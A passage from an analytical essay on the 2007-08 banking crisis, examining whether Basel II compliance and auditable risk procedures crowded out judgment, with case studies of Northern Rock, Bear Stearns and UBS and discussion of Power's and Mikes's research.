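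The label "light touch" oversimplifies this regulation. The FSA says it never used the term, always had clear rules, and often used its powers to make firms improve. Closer inspection did not guarantee safety either. In the United States, a bank the size of Citibank had more than 30 examiners from one agency permanently on site, checking records as detailed as individual loan files. Citibank's parent still needed a government rescue in 2008. After the crisis, the FSA compared several countries' methods and found no reason to think the American style worked better.

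Northern Rock shows how badly the British method could fail. About eighteen months before the Bank of England rescued the bank, an FSA panel decided that it merited the lightest regime and extended the gap between its major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The Independent, citing the FSA's internal audit, reported that Northern Rock was the only high-impact firm with no risk mitigation program. From January 2005 to early August 2007, the FSA held eight "close and continuous" meetings with the bank, five of them on a single day and two by telephone. The newspaper compared this with an average of 43 at the five largest retail banks.

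Much of that was bad execution, which more meetings would have fixed. *The Turner Review* makes the more damaging admission that even where the FSA supervised banks properly by its own standards, it had not been aggressive enough in demanding changes to business models that were too risky. The FSA's board had not gone that far a year earlier. Its statement of March 2008, carried in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern*, confirmed its support for the existing philosophy and repeated that firms' boards and managements carried the primary responsibility.

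Under the FSA's method, the supervisor relied on the bank's directors to judge the risks, and the directors could take a good review from the supervisor as a sign that they had judged them well. *The Turner Review* does not prove that directors reasoned this way.

### What Basel II did to everyone's time

The FSA made the most direct official statement that compliance work used up the capacity for other thinking. It says that the attention it did pay to the soundness of banks was heavily skewed toward negotiating and then implementing Basel II, which took "very large skilled resources" at the FSA and in all of the banks. As a result, it says, liquidity and the growth of trading books got too little attention.

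Both examples are what we would expect if work on credit models was diverting effort from other risks. In both areas, the risks were growing quickly but the rules weren't changing, so there was nothing new to implement. Credit models had a deadline and an approval process, and a specialist who could have asked hard questions about short-term funding was much more likely to be validating default estimates.

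The passage is weak evidence, though, because the FSA gives no figures for staff, hours or budgets, and it was judging in hindsight with failures to explain. In the passage's favor, the FSA was criticizing its own priorities as well as the banks', and it had direct experience of both sides of the work.

In the same paragraph, it also attributes the failure to spot emerging problems to a lack of analysis of the financial system as a whole. If this other explanation is right, freeing the Basel II specialists would have achieved little, because they would have kept looking at banks one at a time.

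Diversion of effort probably made the neglect of liquidity worse, but the case for it as the main cause is weak. The FSA had staff with time to study markets. Its *Financial Risk Outlook 2006* expected continued stability but warned that credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, were at historic lows and that this increased the uncertainty. What the FSA lacked was a way to turn a published worry about markets into a demand on a particular bank. The FSA was also able to change course while Basel II was under negotiation. Between 2002 and 2004 it overhauled the supervision of insurers' finances, and it credits those changes with helping insurers through the crisis.

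### What grew inside the banks

In 1999 a committee chaired by Nigel Turnbull published guidance on internal control for the directors of British listed companies. Internal control means the checks an organization uses to make sure its staff do what they should, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment. The guidance made directors responsible for maintaining a sound system of these checks, based on the company's risks, and for reviewing whether it worked. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to accountants, Power (2004) said that schools, hospitals and charities were also adopting the guidance as a blueprint.

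In the United States the equivalent blueprint came from COSO, a committee sponsored by accounting and auditing bodies. It published a framework for internal control in the early 1990s and by 2004 was rebuilding it as a framework for enterprise risk management, which means managing all of an organization's risks together instead of leaving each department to handle its own. The board sets a "risk appetite", the amount of risk the organization is willing to bear. Managers then identify what could threaten the organization's objectives, put controls in place and act when a risk exceeds its limit. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the directors of companies listed in America to assess their controls over financial reporting, and their auditors to give an opinion on the result.

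Large banks faced these demands both as listed companies and as regulated firms. Basel II relied on banks' internal systems, and the FSA's *Organisational systems and controls* (2006), a consultation on rules for firms, had separate chapters on compliance and internal audit, risk control, and record keeping. Banks created the role of chief risk officer to manage all this work.

Banks commonly arranged this work as three lines of defense, a model with no agreed inventor. Suppose a lending team, the first line, wants to lend £50 million to a property developer. The team will earn a bonus if the loan goes ahead, so a second line outside the team checks the developer's rating, the bank's limits on property lending and the relevant rules. Those people might be careless or give in to pressure, so internal auditors, the third line, later pull a sample of files to see whether the checks took place.

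An auditor who opens the file a year later can see that the risk department received the proposal, that the committee had a quorum and that the right people signed, but will find it much harder to tell whether the committee seriously debated property prices. The third line therefore tends to reward the first two for keeping good records. The arrangement also gives the first two lines a reason to relax, because the lenders know that the risk department will look at the loan, and the risk department knows that the lenders are supposed to own the risk. Parliament later complained of false security, which fits both weaknesses.

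Merrill Lynch had no chief risk officer, so an excess of auditable risk functions cannot alone explain why banks failed.

### Why auditable procedures spread

Michael Power studied the growth of checking for years before it became a question about banks. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) was mostly about British public services, which governments had moved from running directly to overseeing through regulators and organizations' own controls. Both kinds of oversight required something that could be inspected. According to LSE's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, a summary of the research, Power found that value-for-money audits were meant to examine whether policies worked but in practice drew attention to measurable outputs and costs. Organizations also changed themselves to make inspection possible.

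In the 2004 lecture Power applied this to risk. His main distinction is between primary risk, such as the danger that a loan will go bad, and secondary risk, the danger of being blamed for it. A lender who fears blame has good reason to spend time documenting that everyone followed the procedure. Power gives the example of university staff who worried about complaints and wrote such bland references for students that employers stopped relying on them and hired consultants to make their own checks. No individual was behaving unreasonably, and Power says each regulation was reasonable too. But each regulation required a control system to show compliance, and together they pushed honest opinions out of the written record.

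Regulators added to the demand. Power cited the FSA's philosophy as an example of risk-based regulation, in which the regulator treats a firm with good control systems as lower risk and supervises it more lightly. A bank could therefore face fewer inspections if it had controls that an inspector would recognize. Each scandal also tended to bring more formal control. Power notes that the murders committed by the doctor Harold Shipman became a question about systems for registering and monitoring doctors.

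Three years before the crisis, the lecture predicted that people would be "increasingly distracted from first order risk issues".

### The logic of the audit trail

In accounting, an audit trail is the series of documents linking a figure in the accounts to the transaction behind it. An auditor can start with the total for sales and work back to a single invoice. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, describes building an audit trail in two steps. People first record what they did in a simplified, standard form, which Power calls a primary trace. The organization then combines these traces into an account of its performance.

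A credit officer might visit a company and come away uneasy because most of its sales go to one customer, but the bank's form has boxes only for the credit rating, the collateral and the approval. The officer fills them in. The risk department then combines thousands of these forms and reports to the board that 98% of files are complete and the average rating is stable. An auditor can trace both figures back to the forms and confirm them, but won't find the officer's concern about the customer because the form had no place for it.

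Power adds, as a third element, that people who repeatedly produce records come to treat them as the facts about performance, even if they know how crude the records are. He draws on research into rankings in education, where managers who thought the rankings undermined their values still gave more and more attention to the data behind them. It is therefore hard to tell whether people who document instead of analyzing are sincere or cynical, because the same person may complain about a form and still rely on the report.

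*The risk management of nothing* (2009) applied the argument to the crisis. *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a review on the blog Eight to Late that quotes the essay at length, sets out three objections to enterprise risk management. The first is that no organization has a single risk appetite, since a sales team and an audit team will never want the same amount of risk. The second is that detailed controls encourage people to follow rules mechanically. The third is that the framework focuses on risks inside the organization and misses its connections to other organizations.

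On the second point, Power observes that compliance is hard work that puts daily pressure on staff, but it is also a "cognitively comfortable world", because anyone who has followed the procedure can feel that they have done the job properly. Imagining how the bank might fail is uncomfortable and has no obvious end, so someone with a free hour will usually choose compliance work instead. Compliance can therefore divert effort from thinking about risk even when the bank has enough staff.

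The third objection is that an audit trail is poorly suited to risks that extend beyond one organization. The trail starts with an event that somebody in the organization can record and ends in a report on that organization, and every control along the way needs an owner with authority over it. A bank can appoint an owner for its property loans. It is much less obvious who should own the risk created when twenty other banks borrow from the same money market funds, since no transaction records it and no manager can control it. Power pointed out in an LSE magazine in 2016 that people had discussed the danger of a collapse of the whole system for many years before the crisis. But the documents and calculations that dealt with this danger were about the solvency of individual banks, and were based on the assumption that if every bank was sound, the system was too.

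This is partly because a single bank, audited or not, can do little about the fragility of the whole system and gains little by studying it. But that doesn't excuse a bank for failing to study its own dependence on other lenders, which was the connection that mattered most in 2007.

Power therefore proposes that people from different departments work through scenarios together and argue about where they lead. *The risk management of nothing* suggests learning from business continuity management, the planning that keeps an organization running through a disaster such as a fire, because it brings different specialists together and has to consider what happens outside the building.

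Power offers an interpretation of how organizations changed, supported by wide reading and examples, but does not measure how a sample of banks spent their time. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) addresses three criticisms of the original book: that it relied too much on Britain, that it looked mainly at places where the predicted effects had occurred, and that it lacked a mechanism. The two-step model supplies the missing mechanism. The second criticism is the most serious for anyone using the argument to explain bank failures, because we can't learn how often auditing crowded out judgment from a theory built on cases where it did.

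Power thinks some records are useful, and in the 2016 article he accepts the surgeon Atul Gawande's case for checklists, which save lives in operating theaters and cockpits. Surgeons use a checklist close to the decision, and it helps them directly. Problems arise when people keep a document mainly so that someone else can judge them later. Many documents, such as a bank's register of its main risks, serve both purposes, and Power's approach is to find out which one dominates by watching people work.

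### Seven banks under the same rules

In *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (2011), the accounting scholar Anette Mikes used observation and interviews to test Power's expectation that measurement would keep spreading into areas that belong to human judgment. Mikes conducted 75 interviews at two large banks between 2001 and 2005, and another 53 at five more banks between 2006 and 2010. During the first period, Mikes had an office in the risk department of one of the two banks. All the names are pseudonyms.

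| Bank | How senior risk officers used models | Their part in major decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser | For as many risks as possible, with pay linked to the results | Small |
| A | Wherever past losses on similar loans gave a pattern | Small |
| B | As a common measure of risk for the whole business | Small |
| C | For market and credit risk | Large; the chief risk officer sat on the executive board |
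| Goethebank | As indicators of trends | Large; they set the agenda of the board's risk committee |
| D | As an aid to judgment | Challenged the business units' growth plans |
| E | As one input among several | Approved large loans in advance |

Fraser behaved as Power predicted. Its risk managers judged their progress by how much of the bank's risk their models covered, and they described quantified methods as more "professional" than the judgment of the old treasurer and head of credit. They calculated economic capital, a bank's own model-based estimate of the capital it needs to absorb an extreme loss, for every business unit. They extended the calculation to risks such as computer failures and tax disputes, but classed strategic risk as uncontrollable. Having limited themselves to what they could measure, they had little part in discussions of strategy.

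Fraser's economic capital figures were less objective than they looked. In the 1990s the team responsible for them thought that some units were taking more risk than the figures showed, and it proposed a new way to divide the total. The bank's fastest-growing and most profitable unit objected that its share would be far too high. After two years of argument the team's head left the bank, and the successor came from the unit that had won the argument. In 2002 a steering group that included the most powerful units unanimously approved a compromise that did not radically change any division's share. A director who later saw the figure for that unit could not have told how much of it came from analysis and how much from compromise.

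At Goethebank the three most senior risk officers met to discuss the most dangerous things that could happen, and reported to the board on what the bank was doing about them. In the risk committees of its insurance business, quantitative analysis got 15 to 30 minutes and special topics that nobody could quantify got 45 to 90. Bank E's deputy chief risk officer turned down a loan to an American sugar company whose accounts looked fine, because the business depended on subsidies that politicians could remove. Politicians later removed the subsidies, and the company failed. The deputy recalled that people had grumbled about the refusal and that nobody offered congratulations afterward.

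Regulation does not explain the difference between the two groups. All seven banks faced similar international rules and were working on similar projects, including models for the three main types of risk and for economic capital. Fraser and Goethebank were also about the same size and had a similar range of business, apart from Fraser's large investment bank. Both had built up their risk departments after painful losses.

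Mikes's explanation is what she calls calculative culture, meaning whether a bank's risk officers see a model's output as a close picture of the risk or as a rough guide. Risk officers also defined their job accordingly. At the measurement banks, they used judgment to design the model and were then supposed to accept its result, while at the others they used the result to start a discussion. The skeptics also tended to rely on long experience of the business. Goethebank's director of operational risk was a traditional banker who had spent much of his career in operations. When regulators wanted banks to calculate capital for operational failures, he asked, "why should I put all my resources into something that is senseless?"

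Goethebank did the calculations that the rules required, chose the basic method for operational risk and treated its economic capital figures as largely a compliance exercise. Its risk officers then spent their time on other work. Fraser made the same regulatory requirements the center of its risk management. A bank evidently has some choice about how much effort it diverts to required measurement, and it may protect its judgment by being frank that some of its work is only compliance.

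Risk officers' influence also depended on their bank's circumstances. Goethebank's top managers had recently made expensive strategic mistakes and wanted to hear from someone new. Bank E made loans so large that one failure could destroy it, so it had an obvious reason to let risk officers refuse them. Bank D's chief risk officer did not have the same power of approval and played devil's advocate instead. A colleague there said that standards slip during a boom until a loan that was unthinkable two years earlier becomes acceptable, and admitted that it was very hard for a risk manager to be the first to call a halt.

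Banks A and B, which both lost heavily in the crisis, give the clearest sign that responsibility had moved elsewhere. Bank A's chief risk officer had told the board how expected losses were moving and left it to the chief executive and directors to consider major changes in the outside world. Bank B's director of risk methodologies said afterward that the models had not failed and that people had lacked the imagination to think about what could go wrong. Asked about recommending that the bank spend money to reduce its risks before the danger was certain, the director said, "it's not my job". Nobody was looking out for such dangers if the board assumed that the risk department was doing so.

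Mikes shows that banks under the same rules could keep exercising judgment. Whether judgment made them safer is less clear, because the study did not compare the seven banks' losses, and some of the interviews took place after the crisis, when risk officers had strong reason to present themselves as skeptical or blameless. The banks also do not divide neatly into those that relied on models and those that relied on judgment. Bank C was firmly committed to models, but during the crisis its chief risk officer asked every morning for a list of the nine positions that could each cost the bank half a billion in a quarter, and accepted that the figures might be wrong because checking them would take months. The study tests Power's claims about measurement better than his claims about paperwork, since Mikes did not set out to count forms or the hours people spent on them.

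Skepticism about numbers also had drawbacks. In 2002, during a crisis among European insurers, Goethebank's economic capital team noticed that the risk in the insurance division's share portfolio was getting worse. Goethebank's managers treated such figures only as indications and did not act until losses appeared in the accounts.

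## 2007 and 2008: banks that met the rules and failed

In August 2007 the market for short-term loans to banks seized up, and over the next year several banks with good capital ratios needed a rescue or a lot of new capital. Official inquiries produced an unusually full public record of three of them, Northern Rock in Britain, Bear Stearns in America and UBS in Switzerland. The inquiries set out what the rules required of each bank, what managers and supervisors knew beforehand, and how they explained themselves afterward.

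### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a building society, a savings and mortgage bank that belongs to its members, until it listed on the stock market in 1997. Shin (2009), in *Reflections on Northern Rock*, reports that the bank's assets grew from £17.4 billion in June 1998 to £113.5 billion in June 2007, or about 23% a year. Retail deposits, which come from ordinary savers, grew only from £10.4 billion to about £24 billion, so their share of the bank's liabilities fell from 60% to 23%. Northern Rock borrowed the difference from investors and other banks. Its rivals also came to rely less on retail deposits, though their shift was smaller. The median large British bank got 28% of its funding from other sources in 2000 and 48% in 2007.

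The capital rule measured the risk that homeowners would stop paying, and by that measure Northern Rock looked very safe. It had almost no subprime loans, and its arrears were less than half the industry average. The 1996 liquidity rule required a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to get through the first week of a crisis, which would give the authorities time to respond. Neither rule limited how much a bank could borrow from the markets. Building societies faced such a limit, and the head of their trade association later told MPs that Northern Rock would not have ended the same way if it had remained a building society.

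Early in 2007, Northern Rock told investors it expected to gain a lot from Basel II because its lending carried little risk, according to MPA's *Northern Rock reveals strong Q1 trading*. The FSA approved its models on June 29. Adam Applegarth, the chief executive, told MPs that the approval process had taken two and a half years and that the approval cut the risk weight on the bank's home loans from 50% to 15%. At the 8% minimum, that meant £1.20 of capital for every £100 of home loans instead of £4.

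Northern Rock published its half-year results on July 25. The blog post *Northern Rock interesting angle* (2007) quotes the bank's statement that "the benefits of Basle II enable us to increase" the interim dividend by 30%. The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* reported that the bank also planned to buy back shares and warned that higher interest rates would slow its profits. The transitional floors would release the capital only gradually, so the bank was raising its payout based on a surplus that it expected over the next three or four years.

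The FSA was less content than its approval implied. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, told MPs that in the month of the approval it had been very unhappy with Northern Rock's stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a bad scenario, and had asked for more work on liquidity. Applegarth, Northern Rock's chief executive, seems to have understood the request differently. He remembered it as mainly about bad loans, such as the effect of a 40% fall in house prices. The approval had a date, a legal effect and a dividend attached to it, whereas the FSA raised its misgivings as a request for further work.

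The directors had thought about funding. Derek Wanless, a non-executive director, said that the board had signed off 20 scenarios, 15 of which involved liquidity, including two in which the bank had trouble selling bonds backed by its mortgages. Matt Ridley, the chairman, said that official warnings about wholesale funding had influenced the board's decisions. The board reasoned that if lenders became choosier, they would favor a bank with low-risk mortgages. It had not tested what would happen if all the markets closed at once and stayed closed, which Applegarth said was "deemed implausible", according to the account preserved in News Sniffer's *Rock risks 'were not foreseeable'*.

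On August 9 the French bank BNP Paribas closed three funds that had invested in subprime mortgages, and short-term lending between banks almost stopped. Northern Rock told the FSA about its funding problems on August 13. The bank had few committed credit lines. The American mortgage lender Countrywide, by contrast, had paid banks for such lines every year, and it drew $11.5 billion from them on August 17. In September Northern Rock tried to sell £5 billion of mortgage bonds but found no buyers. The BBC reported on September 13 that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for help, and the next morning savers began to queue outside its branches.

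| Northern Rock's funding | June 2007 | December 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds repaid from pools of its mortgages | £45.7 billion | £43.1 billion |
| Covered bonds (long-term, secured on mortgages) | £8.1 billion | £8.9 billion |
| Retail deposits | £24.4 billion | £10.5 billion |
| Other borrowing from banks and investors | £26.7 billion | £11.5 billion |
| Bank of England | none | £28.5 billion |

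Shin points out that professional lenders had been declining to renew short-term loans for a month before any saver queued. They did not necessarily think badly of the mortgages, because lenders who cut their own risks in a crisis lend less to everyone, which amounts to a run on any borrower that depends on them. The board had considered whether its mortgages were good enough to attract lenders, but not what would happen if those lenders had to cut their lending.

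In January 2008, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* (*The Run on the Rock*) called Northern Rock's directors "the principal authors" of its difficulties and their business model reckless. It also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty. In March, the FSA's internal auditors found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers on how changing markets threatened its business model, that the supervisors' own managers had not checked their work properly, and that the FSA had assigned too few people, according to *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008). The FSA judged banks largely by their procedures, but it had not recorded key meetings of its own, as *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* notes.

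The auditors concluded that the failings were not systemic. Executives of several leading British banks disagreed when American diplomats asked them, according to an embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The FSA also suggested that the crisis might have arisen even under proper supervision. Vince Cable, the Liberal Democrats' finance spokesman, called this a "total cop-out" and asked for intelligent regulators rather than "legions of box tickers" (Walsh, 2008). But the FSA may have been right about this. Its chairman admitted that its stress tests had left out a general crisis in the credit markets (*FSA under fire over Northern Rock*), so more meetings about the same tests might not have changed much.

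Northern Rock is probably the best public evidence of a bank taking comfort from regulatory approval, because the bank itself linked the FSA's decision to a larger payout. Part of that link is arithmetic, since a lower capital requirement leaves a surplus that a board can pay to shareholders without believing the supervisor has declared the bank safe. But the approval may also have influenced the board's thinking about funding. The directors were counting on the quality of their mortgages to keep lenders loyal, and the FSA had just accepted models under which those mortgages needed less than a third of the old capital. The FSA had therefore endorsed the premise that the mortgages were sound, though not the conclusion that lenders would stay. It remains uncertain whether any director took the approval as reassurance about funding.

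RBS, a much larger bank, told its shareholders that summer that the FSA "has endorsed our Basel II programme" (American Banker, *Royal Bank Scotland 1st Half Table Of Financial Results*). Banks evidently expected regulatory approval to reassure investors, which makes it more likely that it also reassured some directors.

The mortgages turned out to be riskier than a 15% weight implied. By July 2009, during a deep recession, Northern Rock was under government ownership and its capital had fallen below the regulatory minimum, according to Property Reporter's *Northern Rock reports a loss of £724.2m*.

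### Bear Stearns and the SEC

Bear Stearns ran out of willing lenders in March 2008 while its capital ratio was still above the SEC's 10% standard. The SEC's Office of Inspector General then examined the agency's supervision of the firm in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). For that report, finance professor Albert Kyle reviewed the internal memos in which SEC staff had recorded their views of the firm.

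The SEC had supervised Bear Stearns as a whole only since November 2005, under a voluntary program for large investment banks. Firms joined because the program let them calculate capital with their own models, and because the European Union might otherwise have restricted their business there. About 13 people monitored the firms and seven inspected them.

Bear Stearns met the program's capital and liquidity requirements throughout, according to its own figures. In early March 2008 it had about $21 billion in cash and easily sold assets, against a required $5 billion.

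SEC staff also knew of risks that neither figure reflected. Before they let Bear Stearns into the program, they could see that its holdings of mortgage securities had grown for years and exceeded its internal limits. They learned that its risk department was persistently understaffed, at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and worked close enough to the traders to raise doubts about its independence. The department had not reviewed the mortgage models on time, and the firm was unable or unwilling to update them as conditions changed. The firm's assets were about 33 times its capital. The staff often discussed these dangers but did not make the firm reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing.

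Kyle found no sign that the SEC had required the firm to raise more equity before March 2008, or had even pressed it informally. The Inspector General concluded that the staff had acted as if they had no mandate to ask for more while the ratio stayed above 10%. But Basel II's second pillar left room for judgment in such cases, including shortages of liquidity and concentrations of similar loans. The SEC did not use that room, so here a public authority, rather than a bank, relied on the ratio as a proxy.

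The capital ratio did little to reassure investors. A ten-year Bear Stearns bond had recently paid 3.62 percentage points more than US government debt, and by March 2008 the gap was 4.60 points. Because unsecured loans were so expensive, the firm had turned increasingly to secured ones, which its lenders then withdrew. The Inspector General inferred that Bear Stearns had too little capital for its kind of business, even though it met the capital rule.

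A former head of the responsible SEC division blamed the losses of the big investment banks on too little capital and a lack of limits on debt. Before 2004, the broker-dealers inside these firms had to keep their debt below 15 times their net capital or satisfy an alternative formula, and the new program had no such limit. The old limit of 15 is not directly comparable to Bear Stearns's ratio of 33, because it applied to the broker-dealers, not the parent company, used a different definition of capital, and did not bind firms that chose the alternative formula.

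On liquidity, the firm's own judgment was better than the SEC's requirement. The SEC's year-long scenario assumed that secured loans would remain available. By November 2006 Bear Stearns was developing a 60-day test that dropped this assumption and was closer to the length of a real crisis. The firm also began lining up lenders who would commit in advance, which SEC staff believed helped it through the summer of 2007, when two hedge funds that it managed collapsed. Meeting the SEC's standard had therefore not stopped people at Bear Stearns from worrying about the danger that eventually destroyed the firm, but they worked on it for more than a year without doing enough.

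The SEC's approval rested on less checking than anyone relying on it would have assumed. The agency approved four of the five firms it supervised directly, including Bear Stearns, before its inspectors had finished their work. It also let the firms' internal auditors do critical checks that the rules assigned to outside auditors. These findings come from the Inspector General's audit of the SEC, so they are much better evidence of how the SEC thought than of how Bear Stearns's executives did.

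The finding of compliance also has limits. The auditors did not recalculate Bear Stearns's capital or liquidity or try to establish why the firm collapsed, and they had no specific evidence that any of the SEC's shortcomings contributed directly. They also found that the firm had not complied with the spirit of some Basel II standards. One concern was disputed valuations, where two firms on opposite sides of a contract each value it in their own favor, so both can count the same money as capital.

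### UBS

UBS survived only by raising a great deal of new capital. In mid-2007, its Tier 1 ratio was 12.3%, about three times the minimum. Its assets were 2,540 billion Swiss francs, or 378 billion after risk-weighting, and its shareholders' equity was only 2% of the unweighted total. Nine months later, its equity had fallen from 51 billion francs to 16 billion, but its Tier 1 ratio, at 6.9%, was still above the minimum.

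By April 2008 the bank's write-downs had reached $37.4 billion, the most any bank had reported, according to AP's *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008). That month UBS published an explanation for its shareholders. It was based on a study by the bank's general counsel and internal auditors, with help from outside lawyers and accountants, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's conclusions after a separate investigation. Neither account comes from a neutral party, since UBS was explaining its own losses and the Commission, which supervised UBS, conceded that supervisors had also missed the danger.

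The largest losses came from a desk that turned mortgage securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by other securitized debt. The desk sold most of the slices and kept the super-senior ones, because they paid so little interest that few outsiders wanted them. By the time the crisis began, the desk held about $50 billion of them, and UBS eventually wrote off $21.7 billion. The desk had no more than about 40 people, according to *UBS gives a candid account of where it all went wrong*, a repost of a press article.

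UBS hedged many of these positions by buying cover for only the first 2% to 4% of losses, which it presumed was enough. If a $10 billion position with 3% cover lost 30% of its value, the cover would pay $300 million and the bank would lose the other $2.7 billion. UBS's risk controllers regarded such positions as "VaR neutral", which kept them out of the main internal risk reports. The mortgage exposure figures that senior managers saw also excluded the hedged positions. Most of the business lines involved had no limit on the face value of their holdings.

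Because the CDO slices had the top credit rating, the bank's VaR model showed little risk, which kept the capital requirement low. But unlike a top-rated government bond, a top-rated CDO slice can lose value very fast once losses have wiped out the slices beneath it. Internal auditors had told a risk committee about this, and the committee asked for a deeper analysis, which arrived after the crisis had begun.

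The Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly damaged the bank or taken incalculable risks to earn larger bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The people who built up the positions had trusted the bank's risk controls. Their reports to senior managers stayed optimistic until mid-2007, citing the hedges, the ratings and how easily the securities could be sold. Their actions support this, since they added to the positions in the second quarter of 2007 and considered asking for higher limits while the bank's own analysts were warning about subprime loans, as *UBS report lists failures in risk management* also records. However, the analysts had not expected top-rated securities to suffer.

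This is good evidence of reliance on a proxy, and there are signs of a shift of responsibility too. The traders relied on the risk controllers, who relied on the rating agencies. Senior managers had worried about the balance sheet's growth since 2005, but a risk committee rejected hard limits as late as March 2007. UBS also lent money to all its business lines on the same cheap terms, believing its risk controls were sensitive enough to keep them in check. Each arrangement was more dangerous because people assumed another would catch the problem.

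The controllers were under pressure to be quick. Traders found the checks tedious and obstructive, and the Commission thought the controllers had tended to carry them out "as speedily and sparingly as possible". The bank approved the partial hedges one transaction at a time and began the process only after it had acquired the slices, so there was little left to decide. That is close to box-ticking, but the Commission said only that it might have made the controls less effective.

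An internal limit also led UBS to buy the same securities. Varma, in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, quotes the shareholder report on the bank's liquidity reserve, the assets it planned to sell in an emergency. In 2002 UBS's credit controllers lowered their rating for Japan, and the desk that ran the reserve had to cut its holdings there. It began buying American asset-backed securities, including some backed by mortgages and car loans, and had $30 billion of them by June 2007. The desk expected it could sell them within a month at an acceptable price. UBS wrote off $1.99 billion on its liquidity reserves.

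It is harder to say how much of this was due to compliance. UBS itself chose VaR as its main tool for controlling market risk, and the regulators' use of the same measure may only have reinforced a mistake the bank would have made anyway. The rule could also have encouraged the trade by raising its return on capital. For example, if a super-senior slice earned 20 cents a year on every $100 after funding and hedging, holding $8 of capital against it would give a return of 2.5%, which no investment bank would want. Holding $1 would give 20%. A trader could respond to those returns without believing that a low capital requirement meant low risk.

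The UBS record offers little support for the idea that compliance work crowded out other thinking. The House of Commons Treasury Committee said in *Banking Crisis* that the Basel rules had arguably made matters worse "by distracting the attention of leading experts". At UBS, the main distraction came from the business decision to set up and then close an in-house hedge fund company, Dillon Read Capital Management. Bringing its staff and positions back into the investment bank occupied senior managers during the months when they could still have cut the mortgage exposure.

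UBS later stopped including its American mortgage exposures in its daily VaR, saying VaR was not "an adequate measure" for such illiquid positions or a suitable way to control them. According to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, this cut the reported figure from 665 million francs to 306 million. In the same quarter, the bank's losses exceeded VaR on 11 days. At 99% confidence, that should happen less than once a quarter on average.

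The Commission also found that UBS had broken the Swiss banking law requirement of proper business conduct by failing to assess or limit these risks. So the bank had met its capital requirement while breaching a broader duty to exercise judgment. But the Commission reached this finding with hindsight, too late to help UBS avoid the losses, and it still regarded the decision to do without balance-sheet limits as a legitimate business choice.

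### What compliant failures leave open

Almost every large bank was above the capital minimum in 2007, so counting the compliant banks that failed cannot show whether meeting the rules made banks less careful. If 100 banks all comply and ten fail, both the ten failures and the 90 survivors met the rules.

A bad rule could explain much of what happened at Northern Rock. A requirement to survive one week did not protect the bank when markets stayed shut for months, and the limit on building societies would have prevented the problem without any change in the directors' thinking.

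A deliberate gamble could look the same from outside. Relying on short-term borrowing without committed credit lines raised profits as long as the markets stayed open, because short-term borrowing was cheaper than the alternatives and credit lines cost money every year. The directors may have believed the danger was negligible or thought the risk was worth taking. The Commission's findings make a deliberate gamble less likely at UBS, but they can't rule it out because the inquiry depended partly on what people said about their own motives.

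Luck also played a part. Northern Rock made only a few large bond sales a year, and one happened to be due five weeks after the markets froze. The Commission accepted "bad luck" as part of the explanation for UBS, though it admitted this might sound suspect. Luck cannot be the whole explanation, because some of UBS's competitors had started to reduce their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006.

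Much of the evidence about what people believed comes from accounts given after the losses, when directors had reason to say that nobody could have foreseen them and traders had reason to say that they had trusted the risk department. Documents from before the losses are stronger evidence. Northern Rock's July results show the bank using regulatory approval to raise its dividend, and the SEC's memos show that the agency saw the risks and did not act on them. At UBS, an internal paper from the end of May 2007 forecast considerable growth in securitization and called for a substantial increase in the VaR limits. The people who wrote it do not seem to have been hiding a danger they understood.

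## 2009: what the Turner and Walker reviews found

In October 2008 the British Chancellor asked Adair Turner, the new chairman of the FSA, to examine the causes of the crisis and recommend changes to regulation and supervision. In February 2009 the prime minister asked David Walker, a veteran banker, to examine how boards had governed the banks. Turner reported in March and Walker in November, after a consultation draft in July. Both reviews considered whether compliance had taken the place of judgment, but neither made it the main explanation.

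Each review's instructions shaped its findings. The Turner review looked for rules to change and the Walker review for boards to improve, and each found many. The Walker review also stated that its purpose was not to weigh the causes of the crisis against one another.

### Turner: a mistaken theory of markets

The FSA traced the regulators' mistakes to an assumption, shared by regulators in Britain, America and elsewhere, that financial markets were efficient and rational. They inferred from this that prices reflect real value, that turning loans into tradable securities makes the system more stable, and that past prices yield reliable measures of risk. They also expected investors to discipline reckless banks and competition to weed out useless financial products.

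Events contradicted this theory. If investors had seen the danger, the price of insuring banks' debts with credit default swaps should have risen before the crash. It was higher for Northern Rock than for other banks, but historically low for the sector as a whole. Shareholders pressed banks to return capital they considered excessive. In April 2006 the International Monetary Fund wrote that spreading credit risk among more investors had made the banking system more resilient, but when the losses came, most fell on highly leveraged banks and similar firms.

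A bank director in 2006 who wanted a second opinion on the bank's capital ratio would have found reassurance in its share price, the cost of insuring its debt and the IMF's report. This makes it harder to argue that compliance had displaced judgment, because many directors may have judged the risks for themselves and reached the same wrong conclusion as nearly everyone else.

Turner also criticised risk models for often assuming that profits and losses follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme days almost impossible. Under a normal distribution, the trading desk described earlier, whose daily results have a standard deviation of £1 million, would lose £5 million or more on one day in 3.5 million, or about once in 14,000 years of trading. Under a distribution with the same standard deviation but fatter tails (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), it would lose that much about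 once in 950 days, or less than four years. Yet the desk's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is similar in both cases, at £2.33 million and £2.65 million, so a director who saw only that figure would have little idea how likely a £5 million loss was.

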